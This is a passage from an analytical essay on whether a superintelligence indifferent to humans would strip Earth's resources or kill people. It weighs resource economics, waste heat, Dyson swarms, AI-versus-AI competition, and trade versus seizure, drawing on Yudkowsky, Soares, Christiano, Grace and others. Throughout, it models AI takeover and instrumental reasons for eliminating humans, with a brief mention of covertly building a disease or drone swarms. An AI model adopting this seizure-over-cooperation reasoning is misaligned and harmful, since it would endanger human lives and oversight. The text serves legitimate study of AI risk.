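The most questionable assumption is that C rises with every attribute. This means that having fewer people always frees resources for something the robot wants. It rules out cases where people are worth keeping for the work they do, or where removing them would use more resources than it frees. The model also concerns the long run and, as Neth points out, does not show how soon the harm would come.

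Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a gain for the human, but they admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to hold fixed. The second is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This can guarantee improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

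### When the objective leaves nothing out

Putting everything people care about into the objective does not guarantee a good outcome for them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an agent whose objective rises with every attribute that humans value but trades them off at different rates than humans do. Such an agent moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Assuming that the set of possible states is bounded, they prove that some objective of this kind drives human utility to a given level η or below as the agent's power grows if and only if humans value some point on the frontier at η or less.

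Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong rate of exchange between the two, it spends the whole budget on cheap ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely. The agent with w at 0.4 in the Bit Universe has the same fault, since it burns all the 1s in region h even though it counts them as good. Cross and colleagues show only that such objectives exist, and say that estimating how likely training is to produce one would require further assumptions.

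Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. Their agent receives a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and it finds the best outcome it can reach by that standard. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be within reach, so the objective has to pick out a safe one in many different situations. The number of bits required grows roughly with the number needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes one would have to list before finding an attainable one. For a coding agent that runs software for a business, they suggest that identifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

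In their basic theorem, the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which makes the designer's task look harder than it probably is. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the requirement can still be enormous. For the cases they have in mind, they also assume that a world optimised for an unrelated objective is close to worthless to the designer. Someone who expects an indifferent agent to leave most of the Earth as it was would dispute that assumption.

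Marklund and colleagues find that the danger depends on competence. An agent that acts at random does little damage, and one whose powers are limited by the right amount can do better than the random agent, even with a poor objective.

### Where the taking stops

None of these models includes the resources an agent would use up in taking things. In the Bit Universe the last cell burns as easily as the first, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can lower an omitted attribute without using up any resources. Real deposits tend to get harder to work, because people take the easy part first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do allow for the resources used in their discussion, where they write that the agent will strip a region it is indifferent to "whenever doing so yields net resources". That test can give the wrong answer about how much the agent takes if it is applied to a region as a whole.

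Suppose the hill holds ten loads of stone, and each load saves the builder six hours of other work at the bridge. The first load lies loose and takes one hour to fetch, the second takes two, and so on up to ten hours for the tenth. The net yield of a load is the six hours it saves minus the hours it takes to fetch, so the first five loads gain him 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 hours. The sixth breaks even, and each one after that loses him time. He does best by stopping after five or six loads, with 15 hours gained. Taking all ten would still leave him 5 hours ahead, so stripping the hill "yields net resources", but he has no reason to take the last four loads.

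In general, an indifferent agent keeps taking until the next unit would be worth less to it than the effort and resources needed to get it. This can happen because each unit is less useful than the last, as well as because each is harder to get. If the first load finishes the bridge, the second makes a parapet and the third only a bench, the builder may stop early even though every load is equally easy to fetch.

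The rule also weakens the case for expecting the agent to stay away. If each load saved only four hours, taking the whole hill would require 15 hours more work than it saved, but the builder would still take the first three loads, which would save him a net 6 hours. Similarly, even if stripping the Earth bare would be a waste of effort, an indifferent agent might still take part of it. To show that the agent would leave the Earth alone, one would have to show that even the easiest part was not worth taking.

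An agent's stopping point moves as its methods improve. If better tools halved the time spent on each load, the tenth load would take the builder five hours and save him six, so he would remove the entire hill. An agent that stops at a certain depth today may go deeper once it has better machinery, including machinery built from what it has already taken.

Whether people survive partial extraction depends on whether what remains is livable, which is hard to judge from the amount left. Suppose a builder is quarrying a hill where a village draws its water from a spring in the top layer of rock. Taking half the stone from the top would destroy the spring and make the village unlivable, while taking nine tenths from the far side would leave the villagers with their water. The builder takes whichever stone is easiest to extract, regardless of the spring. On Earth, the resources easiest to reach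 are often at the surface, where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point to sunlight falling on land and the chemical energy in living matter, both of which people depend on for food.

In the Bit Universe, whether an agent is safe or deadly can depend on what the inhabitants need. When the weight w is 0.6, the agent burns one of the three cells in h and leaves X11. The inhabitants survive if they can live on two 1s, but if they need all three, they survive only if w is 1.

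In the hill example, suppose the villagers could stay as long as six of the ten loads remained. To let them stay, the builder would have to stop after four loads and give up the fifth, which is worth one hour to him. Since he is indifferent to the villagers, he takes the fifth load.

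## There is enough elsewhere, and what sparing Earth would cost

Tipler and others think that space offers a superintelligence so many more resources than Earth does that it would go there and leave humans in peace.

### The case for abundance

Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argued that humans and AI systems have no reason to fight, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems will have the entire universe to expand into. He expected the machines to "leave the Earth, and never look back", and compared this to how almost all humans have left the East African Rift Valley, where our species originated.

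Several physical facts support the view that such an agent could find enough elsewhere. The Earth has about 1/450 of the mass of the Sun's planets and 1/333,000 of the mass of the Sun, and it catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. In open space, neither night nor clouds would interrupt a solar panel's supply of sunlight. In a passage reproduced by Elon University, Charles Platt adds that robots don't need to breathe, that zero gravity doesn't disorient them, and that the asteroid belt has vast mineral resources and no regulations about pollution, noise or safety. Humans need air, soil and a mild climate, which are of little use to a computer, so the two would mostly want different places and have less to fight over.

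But both writers describe machines that still use planets. Platt has the robots move only some of their operations into space and imagines them dropping finished products back down to Earth. Tipler thinks that AI systems will colonise the Moon and Mars, or perhaps "take the planets apart". If they would do that despite the size of the universe, its size can't be what protects Earth. Another reason Tipler gives for Earth's safety is that he expects AI systems to be born with a non-violent, scientific attitude. That is a claim about their values, so it doesn't show that an indifferent agent would leave Earth alone. The Rift Valley also fits his argument badly, since millions of people still live and farm there.

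### Taking both

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that maintaining and cooling computers and harvesting sunlight may be easier in space. But an agent that can gain more from the rest of the universe can also strip the Earth, and would still have reason to if doing so yielded more resources than it used. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) similarly argues that it doesn't matter to an AI wholly indifferent to humanity whether the Sun has more energy than all life on Earth, because the AI can harvest both.

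The first load of stone from the builder's hill took one hour to fetch and saved him six. A mountain across the river doesn't change those numbers, but it could change his decision. If he needs only ten loads and the mountain's are easier to fetch, he will take all ten from there. If he works alone, every hour on the hill is an hour he can't spend on the mountain. The hill then has to save him more time per hour of work than the mountain would, which is much harder than just saving more time than it takes.

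A shortage of machines matters less to an agent that can build more of them. Once a digging machine on Earth produces more than enough to replace itself, the agent has reason to build it in addition to the ones in space. A limit on what the agent needs would matter more, because if a fixed amount of energy completely satisfied its goal, it could get all of that energy elsewhere, and abundance would keep the Earth safe. The reply therefore applies only to an agent that can always achieve its goal a little better with a little more energy.

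Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that an agent would use up more resources exploiting the Earth than it got from it, given how readily humans have gained a surplus. The human record is good evidence about an agent that is already here and has at least human technology, but weaker evidence about one that has moved to the asteroid belt, which would have to come back and then overcome the Earth's gravity to carry away whatever it took. However, every AI system starts on Earth, on chips powered by the local grid. The departure Tipler describes comes later, and the agent would have to build its first rockets out of the Earth's materials.

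### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compared a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm) but let Earth's sunlight through, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault could easily spare that amount, but it doesn't follow that he would send it to a stranger who asked.

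Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres away. The fraction is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with that distance as its radius, which is (6.4 × 10⁶ ÷ 3 × 10¹¹)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that Arnault does give money away. One of them put his charitable giving at around $100 million, which would cover the $77 more than a million times. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that he was claiming only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, and Arnault's charity goes to causes that interest Arnault. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and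 there are far more possible things than that.

This answer deals with the charity, but the picture of random spending is less convincing. Another reader pointed out that an AI that takes over has to do something about humans one way or another, because they already exist, while it can ignore most of the other possible uses for $77.

A different reader thought the analogy unfair because humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. A person who recognised their ownership would find it more sympathetic, but an indifferent agent would lose as much by leaving sunlight alone as by handing it over.

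The most substantial objection, made by a critic in the same discussion, is that people fight hard against anyone who tries to take them apart for their atoms. The attacker also has to overcome whatever laws and norms protect them, and other agents, including other AI systems, may come to fear it. In return it gets raw materials that have almost perfect substitutes elsewhere. Even if all these drawbacks are small, the benefit could be smaller. Another reader replied that a sufficiently advanced machine could secretly build a disease or swarms of tiny drones that would kill everyone before anybody could respond. The critic expected such technology to develop gradually and spread widely, so that defences would develop alongside it.

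That disagreement depends on how far ahead of everyone else the first such agent would be, which nobody can infer from the size of the Solar System. But the critic has shown that Yudkowsky goes slightly too far when he says that "if he wanted to" explains almost entirely what Arnault buys, and the $170 billion explains very little. The smaller the Earth's share of what an agent can get, the more easily some other consideration can outweigh it.

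Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI wanted to keep humans alive, it would not need a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This figure covers only the energy in people's food, but crops capture a very small part of the light that falls on them, and people also need air, water and a tolerable climate. To leave the planet as it is, an agent confined to the Earth would have to give up most of its resources, whereas an agent with all of the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of it. So the size of the Solar System gives an indifferent agent no reason to spare the Earth, but it means that a much weaker reason would be enough.

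### What the Earth's energy is worth

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, each square metre of the Earth's land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Soares gives the same ratio from memory in his 2023 essay, saying that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it.

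The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land. At about 10⁸ joules per square metre, the living matter on it holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so in about 40 microseconds it releases as much energy as burning every forest, field and animal on land would. Humans use about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year at present, so the same living matter holds about 25 years' worth of human energy use. Both results are rough, because the figure of 10⁸ joules per square metre is only an order of magnitude.

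The value of the biosphere to an agent therefore depends on how much power the agent has at the time. An agent that had surrounded the Sun would get as much energy from burning the biosphere as from collecting sunlight for another 40 microseconds. For an agent with only the world's present power supply, the biosphere would be an enormous energy reserve, already on the Earth's surface. Soares explains that an agent might want energy sooner so that it could think faster or finish its space probes earlier. Probes that leave earlier can reach a few more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying distant ones out of reach.

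Even in the early period, an agent could get more energy from sunlight than from burning plants. Ten days of sunlight on a square metre bring as much energy as burning everything that grows there, and a year brings about 36 times as much. The sunlight on all land provides about 900 times the energy humans now use. Farmers would starve whether the agent burned their crops or covered their land with solar panels, but an agent that wanted to grow quickly on Earth would have more reason to install the panels.

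The Earth's energy is worth most to the agent at the start, when the agent has the least power to take it and may still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. By the time nobody could stop the agent, the biosphere would be worth almost nothing to it. The resource argument is therefore strongest for the period in between, when the agent no longer needs people but has not yet expanded far beyond the Earth. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

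### Letting the light through

Soares writes that the biosphere will freeze if the AI wraps the Sun in collectors or rips it apart, a threat that doesn't depend on the AI using the biosphere's own energy. The biosphere would certainly freeze if the Sun were gone, but collectors alone might not have that effect. Most of the sunlight they collect ends up as waste heat, whatever it is used for. If the collectors stood between the Sun and the Earth and gave off that heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before. But the energy would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot use, so people would lose their food supply even though the planet stayed fairly warm.

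In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a gap in the swarm that follows the Earth around its orbit is physically possible. The gap would take some managing, because anything nearer the Sun than the Earth orbits faster. Each collector would have to turn edge-on or steer aside as it passed between the Earth and the Sun.

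The gap would also have to be bigger than the $77 figure suggests. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth gets full sunlight only if every line from the Sun's face to the Earth is clear. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area. Most of the light that came through it would miss the Earth. The agent could catch that light with more collectors further out, which would bring its loss back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, plus whatever resources the extra collectors took.

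Sparing the Earth also means leaving its matter where it is. In this case the fraction depends heavily on what else the agent can use:

| What the agent gives up | Share of the total | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people, out of the Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth, out of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
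| The Earth's matter, out of the Sun and planets | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | $510,000 |
| Light through a simple gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| The Earth's matter, out of the planets alone | 2 × 10⁻³ | $380 million |

An agent that is short of rock and metal, and cannot take them from the Sun, would give up a few million times more by sparing the Earth than the $77 comparison implies. But it would also gain less from dismantling the planet than the last row of the table suggests, because pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Once an agent can reach other stars, all the shares in the table become far smaller.

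### Heat and delay

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked him to put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The same shares of Arnault's fortune would be $170 and 17 cents.

Most of this gain would come from saving time. An agent that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill many people, so keeping the Earth livable would slow it down. Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year, and said that the views common at MIRI would imply hours or days. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with the delay. A month fits his range fairly well, because galaxies pass out of reach over billions of years and a month is something like one part in a hundred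 billion of that time.

Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Waste heat is one such by-product. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that it rises in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computation. That is true for computers of a given efficiency, and better designs can only postpone the problem. Humans now use energy at about 1/6,000 of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight, so the direct heating is slight. If fusion plants or power beamed from orbit raised that use a thousandfold, the Earth would have to shed about a sixth more heat. It would warm by about 10°C according to the simplest radiation formula, which leaves out how ice, clouds and oceans would respond.

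A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take a decade if an agent's industry doubled every year and ten months if it doubled every month. The agent would then be using only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output, so Tipler is right that an ambitious machine would have to do most of its growing away from Earth. But the last few doublings before it left could make the planet unlivable, and an indifferent agent would move its industry into space when that became the faster way to grow, whether or not the Earth was still livable.

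This harm would be a side effect. The agent could spare people by building its factories in a slower order or in less convenient places, which would delay it by about a month.

### Guarding against a second machine

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would have a further reason to kill people, because humans who have just built one superintelligence might build another. Humanity alone might stand no chance against the AI, but a rival that humanity built could be a real problem for it. He thinks disassembling people would be easier than making everything the AI owns robust against such a rival, and much easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade the monitoring.

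Christiano disagrees about how many resources this would take. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment and added that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. They would not use much more energy than the people's own bodies, and they could also staff the human habitat. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar argument that an AI with a strong enough advantage over humanity could ensure humanity's survival with few resources, even allowing for the dangers humans might pose later, because the necessary infrastructure would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for humans. But the essay stresses that the AI would still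 need to care enough not to choose extinction, even if avoiding it took almost no resources.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose the agent assigns a one-kilowatt guard to each of eight billion people. If it had the Sun's entire output, the guards would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its energy, well below Christiano's trillionth. If it had only the energy that humans use today, they would use about 40%. An agent at that early stage would probably look for a more efficient safeguard, such as controlling the few factories that can make advanced chips. It might also decide that killing people was easier. Christiano himself says this motive is plausible for a weak AI, which may find it hard to ensure that living humans are no threat.

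### When AIs compete

All these estimates assume that one agent will eventually get everything and can wait without losing much. Christiano points out that the calculation changes if several powerful AI systems are fighting each other. They gain almost nothing as a group by all moving a few days faster, because they can reach the same galaxies either way, but a system that moves a few days faster than its rivals may end up with a much larger share.

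Suppose two AI systems have equally large industries that double every week, and one loses 30 days by keeping the Earth livable. Its rival will then be more than four doublings ahead, or about 20 times as large. If they divide the available resources in proportion to their size, the AI that spared humans gets about 5% instead of 50%, a loss of nine tenths of its share. If both had spared humans, each would have kept its half, and together they would have lost perhaps one part in a hundred billion.

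The result depends on how fast they grow. If their industries doubled once a year, the same 30 days would leave the rival only 6% larger, and the AI that held back would still get between 48% and 49%. But if the two are at war, even a small lead could decide who wins, and the loser might get nothing.

The two AIs could agree to hold back together and would give up very little. But if both are indifferent to humans, neither has any reason to propose this. Even if both slightly prefer that people survive, each has to trust the other to keep the agreement, because the first to break it gains so much. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists this among the situations in which humans would die, provided that the AIs fail to coordinate and that any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by keeping humans alive.

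Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. He thinks an AI might instead kill people for their resources because it did not care about them at all, but he considers this less likely. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, an AI would have far less to gain from killing people quickly, and the argument that it would kill them depends more on its being completely indifferent to them.

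### When a tiny gain is enough

Theorem 2 implies that an agent would take the Earth even for a gain of one part in a trillion if it is wholly indifferent to humans, faces no danger from attacking them and has no use for them alive. But the figures for sunlight, matter and delay show that a very small reason to spare the Earth would be enough to change the agent's decision.

Danger to the agent itself could deter it from attacking. Suppose it would gain one part in a billion by attacking humanity, but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything by doing so. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the expected loss is a thousand times the gain. It would attack only if leaving people alone were about as dangerous. Soares thinks it might be, because people could build a rival. Since the gain is so small, small differences between the two risks matter more than all the energy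 in the biosphere. Anything the agent could gain by trading with living humans would also matter more than that energy, as would a very slight concern for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that none of this would save people. In another part of the supplement to their book, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, most probably by consuming the Earth's resources for some other end. They argue that an AI would not use the 800 gigawatts it would take to keep humanity fed on people unless it cared more about the result than about anything else it could do with that energy. They compare this to how most people never provide the sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed.

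Most people don't dig up the nearest anthill for the food stored in it, because the food isn't worth the trouble. Ants are in danger when someone wants the ground for a road, and the builders seldom think about them. Humans could be in similar danger from an agent that builds solar collectors, overheats the planet or races against rival machines, but in the first two cases the agent could avoid harming them with little sacrifice.

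Christiano concludes that, with so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference about whether humans live or die would outweigh what the agent could gain by taking the Earth. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent might prefer that they die.

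## Humans are worth more alive than dead

A farmer with no feelings about bees may still look after a hive because the bees pollinate his orchard. An agent indifferent to humans might likewise keep them alive because they are useful. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain the agent at most about one part in a billion. If he is right, a service worth slightly more than that would be enough reason to keep humans alive, provided that the agent could not get the same service from another source using fewer resources.

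### Cooperation as a means

Some writers think that almost any agent would cooperate as a means to its goals. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall argued that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this. An AI also has no fixed lifespan, so it would have to hide a crime for ever.

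Hall cites a 2006 World Bank survey that divides wealth into natural resources, produced capital such as factories, and intangible capital, which includes education, skills and institutions. Rich countries had about $439,000 of wealth per person, of which natural resources made up 2% and intangible capital about 80%. A conqueror who killed the population and kept the land would apparently lose most of the wealth.

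However, the survey measures what these things are worth to people. A superintelligence would gain little from a population's education if it already knew more than they did, and it would have no use for their courts and banks once it stopped dealing with them. It would still have uses for land, metal and sunlight. Hall concedes that AIs may differ in ability far more than humans do, which could remove the pressure on the strong ones to return favours. He also writes that when two agents have different goals, each does better by using a resource for its own purposes than by leaving it to the other.

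The AI researcher Mark Waser made a related argument in 2008. He restates it in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser 2014), where he says that any agent with enough foresight will realise that it can disregard others only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Waser credits Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman with the obvious objection that the AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman 2010) concludes that instrumental motives are not enough to make a highly intelligent system benevolent. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon 2010) reports that Fox gave the reason in a talk. He said such motives depend on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and humans may have no such capacity over a superintelligence.

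Waser replies that many diverse agents do better than one immense agent, so sociability will eventually win whether or not anybody can threaten the AI. He accepts that few people share this belief and that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. Even if he is right about diversity, the AI might get it by building many different machines.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree with Waser. They think it reasonable to assume that cooperation is the easiest way for an indifferent agent to get resources from people, but only while the agent is "not much more powerful than the human race in aggregate".

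A highly capable agent may also be bad at cooperating. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that most AI research produces agents that treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback. Once such an agent is deployed, the people and systems around it change in response, so the world it acts in no longer matches the one it was trained on. The paper concludes that even an extremely capable agent trained this way would probably not be cooperative. If so, it might miss deals that would have benefited it.

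### Why people don't trade with ants

People don't trade with ants, and this is a common reason for doubting that an indifferent agent would trade with humans. *We Don't Trade With Ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that this objection misunderstands why people don't trade with ants. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to small cracks, or looking for leaks behind walls. People can't force ants to do this work, and killing them would gain only the tiny amount of food they eat.

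Grace estimates what an ant colony's work would be worth. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass in a few weeks, or about 70 grams of meat a day. That is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh, so the ants could clean it for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

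According to Grace, people cannot bargain with ants because they have no way to ask ants for something or promise them anything in return. Even a simple message would help both sides. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would get them a plate of honey in the garden, nobody would have to put down poison. An AI could talk to humans, so it could make bargains with them that humans cannot make with ants.

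This answers the claim that a great difference in intelligence rules out trade, but it doesn't show that trade would last. The cafeteria's owner would hire the ants only until a robot could sweep the floor for less than $5 a day. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, but adds that this needn't happen as soon as they become very powerful, so humans might keep some niche uses for a while.

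The ants in the kitchen bargain survive because they have somewhere else to go. People could offer to move out of an agent's way, but they would have nowhere to go if it wanted the whole surface of the Earth.

### Hot dogs and buns

Hall goes further than Grace and argues that AIs will gain from trading with humans even if they become much better at everything. He relies on the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even when one is more productive in every line of work. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the law but denies that it protects humans.

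His example has two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. In Freedonia, it takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. In Sylvania, each of those jobs takes 10 hours. Freedonia is faster at both, but its advantage is larger for buns.

Without trade, Freedonia works 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, and Sylvania works 30 and 20. Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and both countries have what they wanted for less work:

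| | Freedonia | Sylvania | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without trade | 26 | 50 | 76 |
| Hours with trade | 25 | 45 | 70 |

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will continue to exist, but keeping workers alive takes food and land. Suppose an hour of work requires the same amount of food and land in either country. Freedonians could make the 60 hot dogs and 60 buns in 52 hours, 18 fewer than the two countries need when they trade. Someone who controlled the land and cared only about output would fill both countries with Freedonians.

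An agent that cared only about Freedonia's supply would do better still without the Sylvanians, because nobody would have to make their half of the food. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's fields would save it two, and it could take them without a fight, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas. They could have gained from peaceful trade with the people already there, but those people's labour was not necessarily more profitable than their land.

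Hall's own example has the same gap. You can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Trading with him gets you goods that would take you another half an hour a day to make yourself. If moving Joe out and using his workshop would save you an hour a day, the law of comparative advantage gives you no reason to let him stay.

### When seizure beats trade

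An indifferent agent compares what it can get from a region by taking it with what it can get by dealing with the people there. Let V be what the region would yield in the agent's own use, C everything the agent would lose by taking it, and T what trade brings after the agent has paid for what it receives. The agent does better by seizing the region if

V − C > T.

The left side is the net gain from seizure, where C includes the fighting, the damage and any retaliation. Comparative advantage shows only that T can be above zero, not how large V or C is.

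An AI could gain from trading with humans and still gain far more by taking their resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers. This saves the human 10,000 joules, because making two hamburgers would have taken 20,000. The AI saves 10 joules, because it uses 10 on the hamburgers instead of 20 on a video. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the human used to make one, so it would do better by taking that energy unless doing so used more than 9,990 joules.

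T also has a ceiling, because however badly the agent wants something, it gains no more from buying it than it would have spent getting it another way. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining someone trying to get the $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him a biscuit. For the sale to work, Arnault must get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the biscuit and have no cheaper way to buy one. In the same way, people who hope to trade for their sunlight would have to use it to produce more of the goods the AI values than the AI could produce with the same light.

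Greater ability makes both conquest and cooperation easier. A more capable agent can find more uses for people and explain more clearly what it wants, but it can also produce substitutes for them more easily, which lowers the maximum value of T. V rises as the agent learns to do more with land and sunlight, and C falls as its weapons improve. Dealing with people also takes time, which could be a serious drawback for a mind as fast as the one Brown imagined.

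Some economists expect work to remain for people even after AI can do every task better. *What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons. Comparative advantage will leave some tasks to human labour, customers may prefer a human to do certain jobs, and people may insist on human judgement in moral decisions. These are good reasons to expect jobs in an economy that humans still control. But an indifferent agent doesn't prefer human service or care who makes moral decisions, so only comparative advantage could give it a reason to employ people.

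### Horses and cows

People can stop keeping a useful animal without becoming hostile to it, as happened with many horses. Suppose a horse does $8 worth of haulage a day and eats $5 worth of hay, so its owner keeps it. Then lorries begin to do the same haulage for $4. The horse could still find work at $4 a day, as comparative advantage predicts, but that no longer pays for its hay. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them, but an agent indifferent to humans wouldn't have that reason to keep humans alive.

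Cows seem to be a better precedent, because people keep them in huge numbers without much concern for their welfare. Soares answers that people haven't yet learned to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, the number of cattle may collapse as well. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to take humans apart once it can rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a drone it doesn't have to pay.

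Soares's answer doesn't settle how soon an agent would find a substitute for humans. People have kept cattle for thousands of years without finding a full substitute, but an agent that can design new machines would probably find one for human labour much sooner. People also wouldn't hope to be kept the way cattle are, since a farmer keeps the herd because it is useful to him and sends each animal to slaughter when that becomes most profitable.

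The comparison between trade and seizure applies to individual people as well as to humanity as a whole. If an agent needs a million technicians, it has a reason to keep them and the people who grow their food alive. It has no such reason to keep the other billions alive, unless killing them would make the technicians stop working.

### Living off what people produce

The most detailed recent case for trade is *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Thompson (2025). The paper models a superintelligence (ASI) that gives no weight to human welfare. The ASI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

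In Thompson's basic model, the ASI moves first. Its best result is to steal without punishment, its next best is to trade, and its worst is to steal and be punished. If it steals, humans punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by leaving the theft unpunished. The ASI can predict their choice, so it trades if it expects punishment and steals otherwise. Whether it trades therefore depends on how easily humans can punish it, as Fox said.

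Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step:

- **Humans can't punish the ASI, but they can move to the territory of a rival.** An ASI that takes too much loses its population and future income, so it limits its taking.
- **Humans have nowhere to go, but the ASI is patient.** It has an interest in how much they produce, because the less they produce, the less it can take. It rules like a rational autocrat, taking part of their output and leaving them enough to keep working.
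- **The ASI has no long-term stake in humanity.** It still can't steal goods that don't yet exist. If people threaten to produce only enough to live on, it has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the ASI is short-sighted.

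This argument works if the ASI wants what people make, but less well if it wants raw materials, such as the zinc in Thompson's own example. Zinc stays in the ground whether or not anyone is alive to mine it, so a strike by human miners would not stop an ASI that could mine it itself.

The same problem affects the role of patience. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and will keep working if the ASI takes 40. It could instead take all 100 at once, after which they produce nothing more. Or it could spend 500 units to clear the people off the land and build machines that yield 150 a year, starting at once. The best plan depends on how much it values next year's income relative to this year's:

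| Weight on next year's income | Take everything once | Take 40 every year | Replace the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | −200 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 133 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

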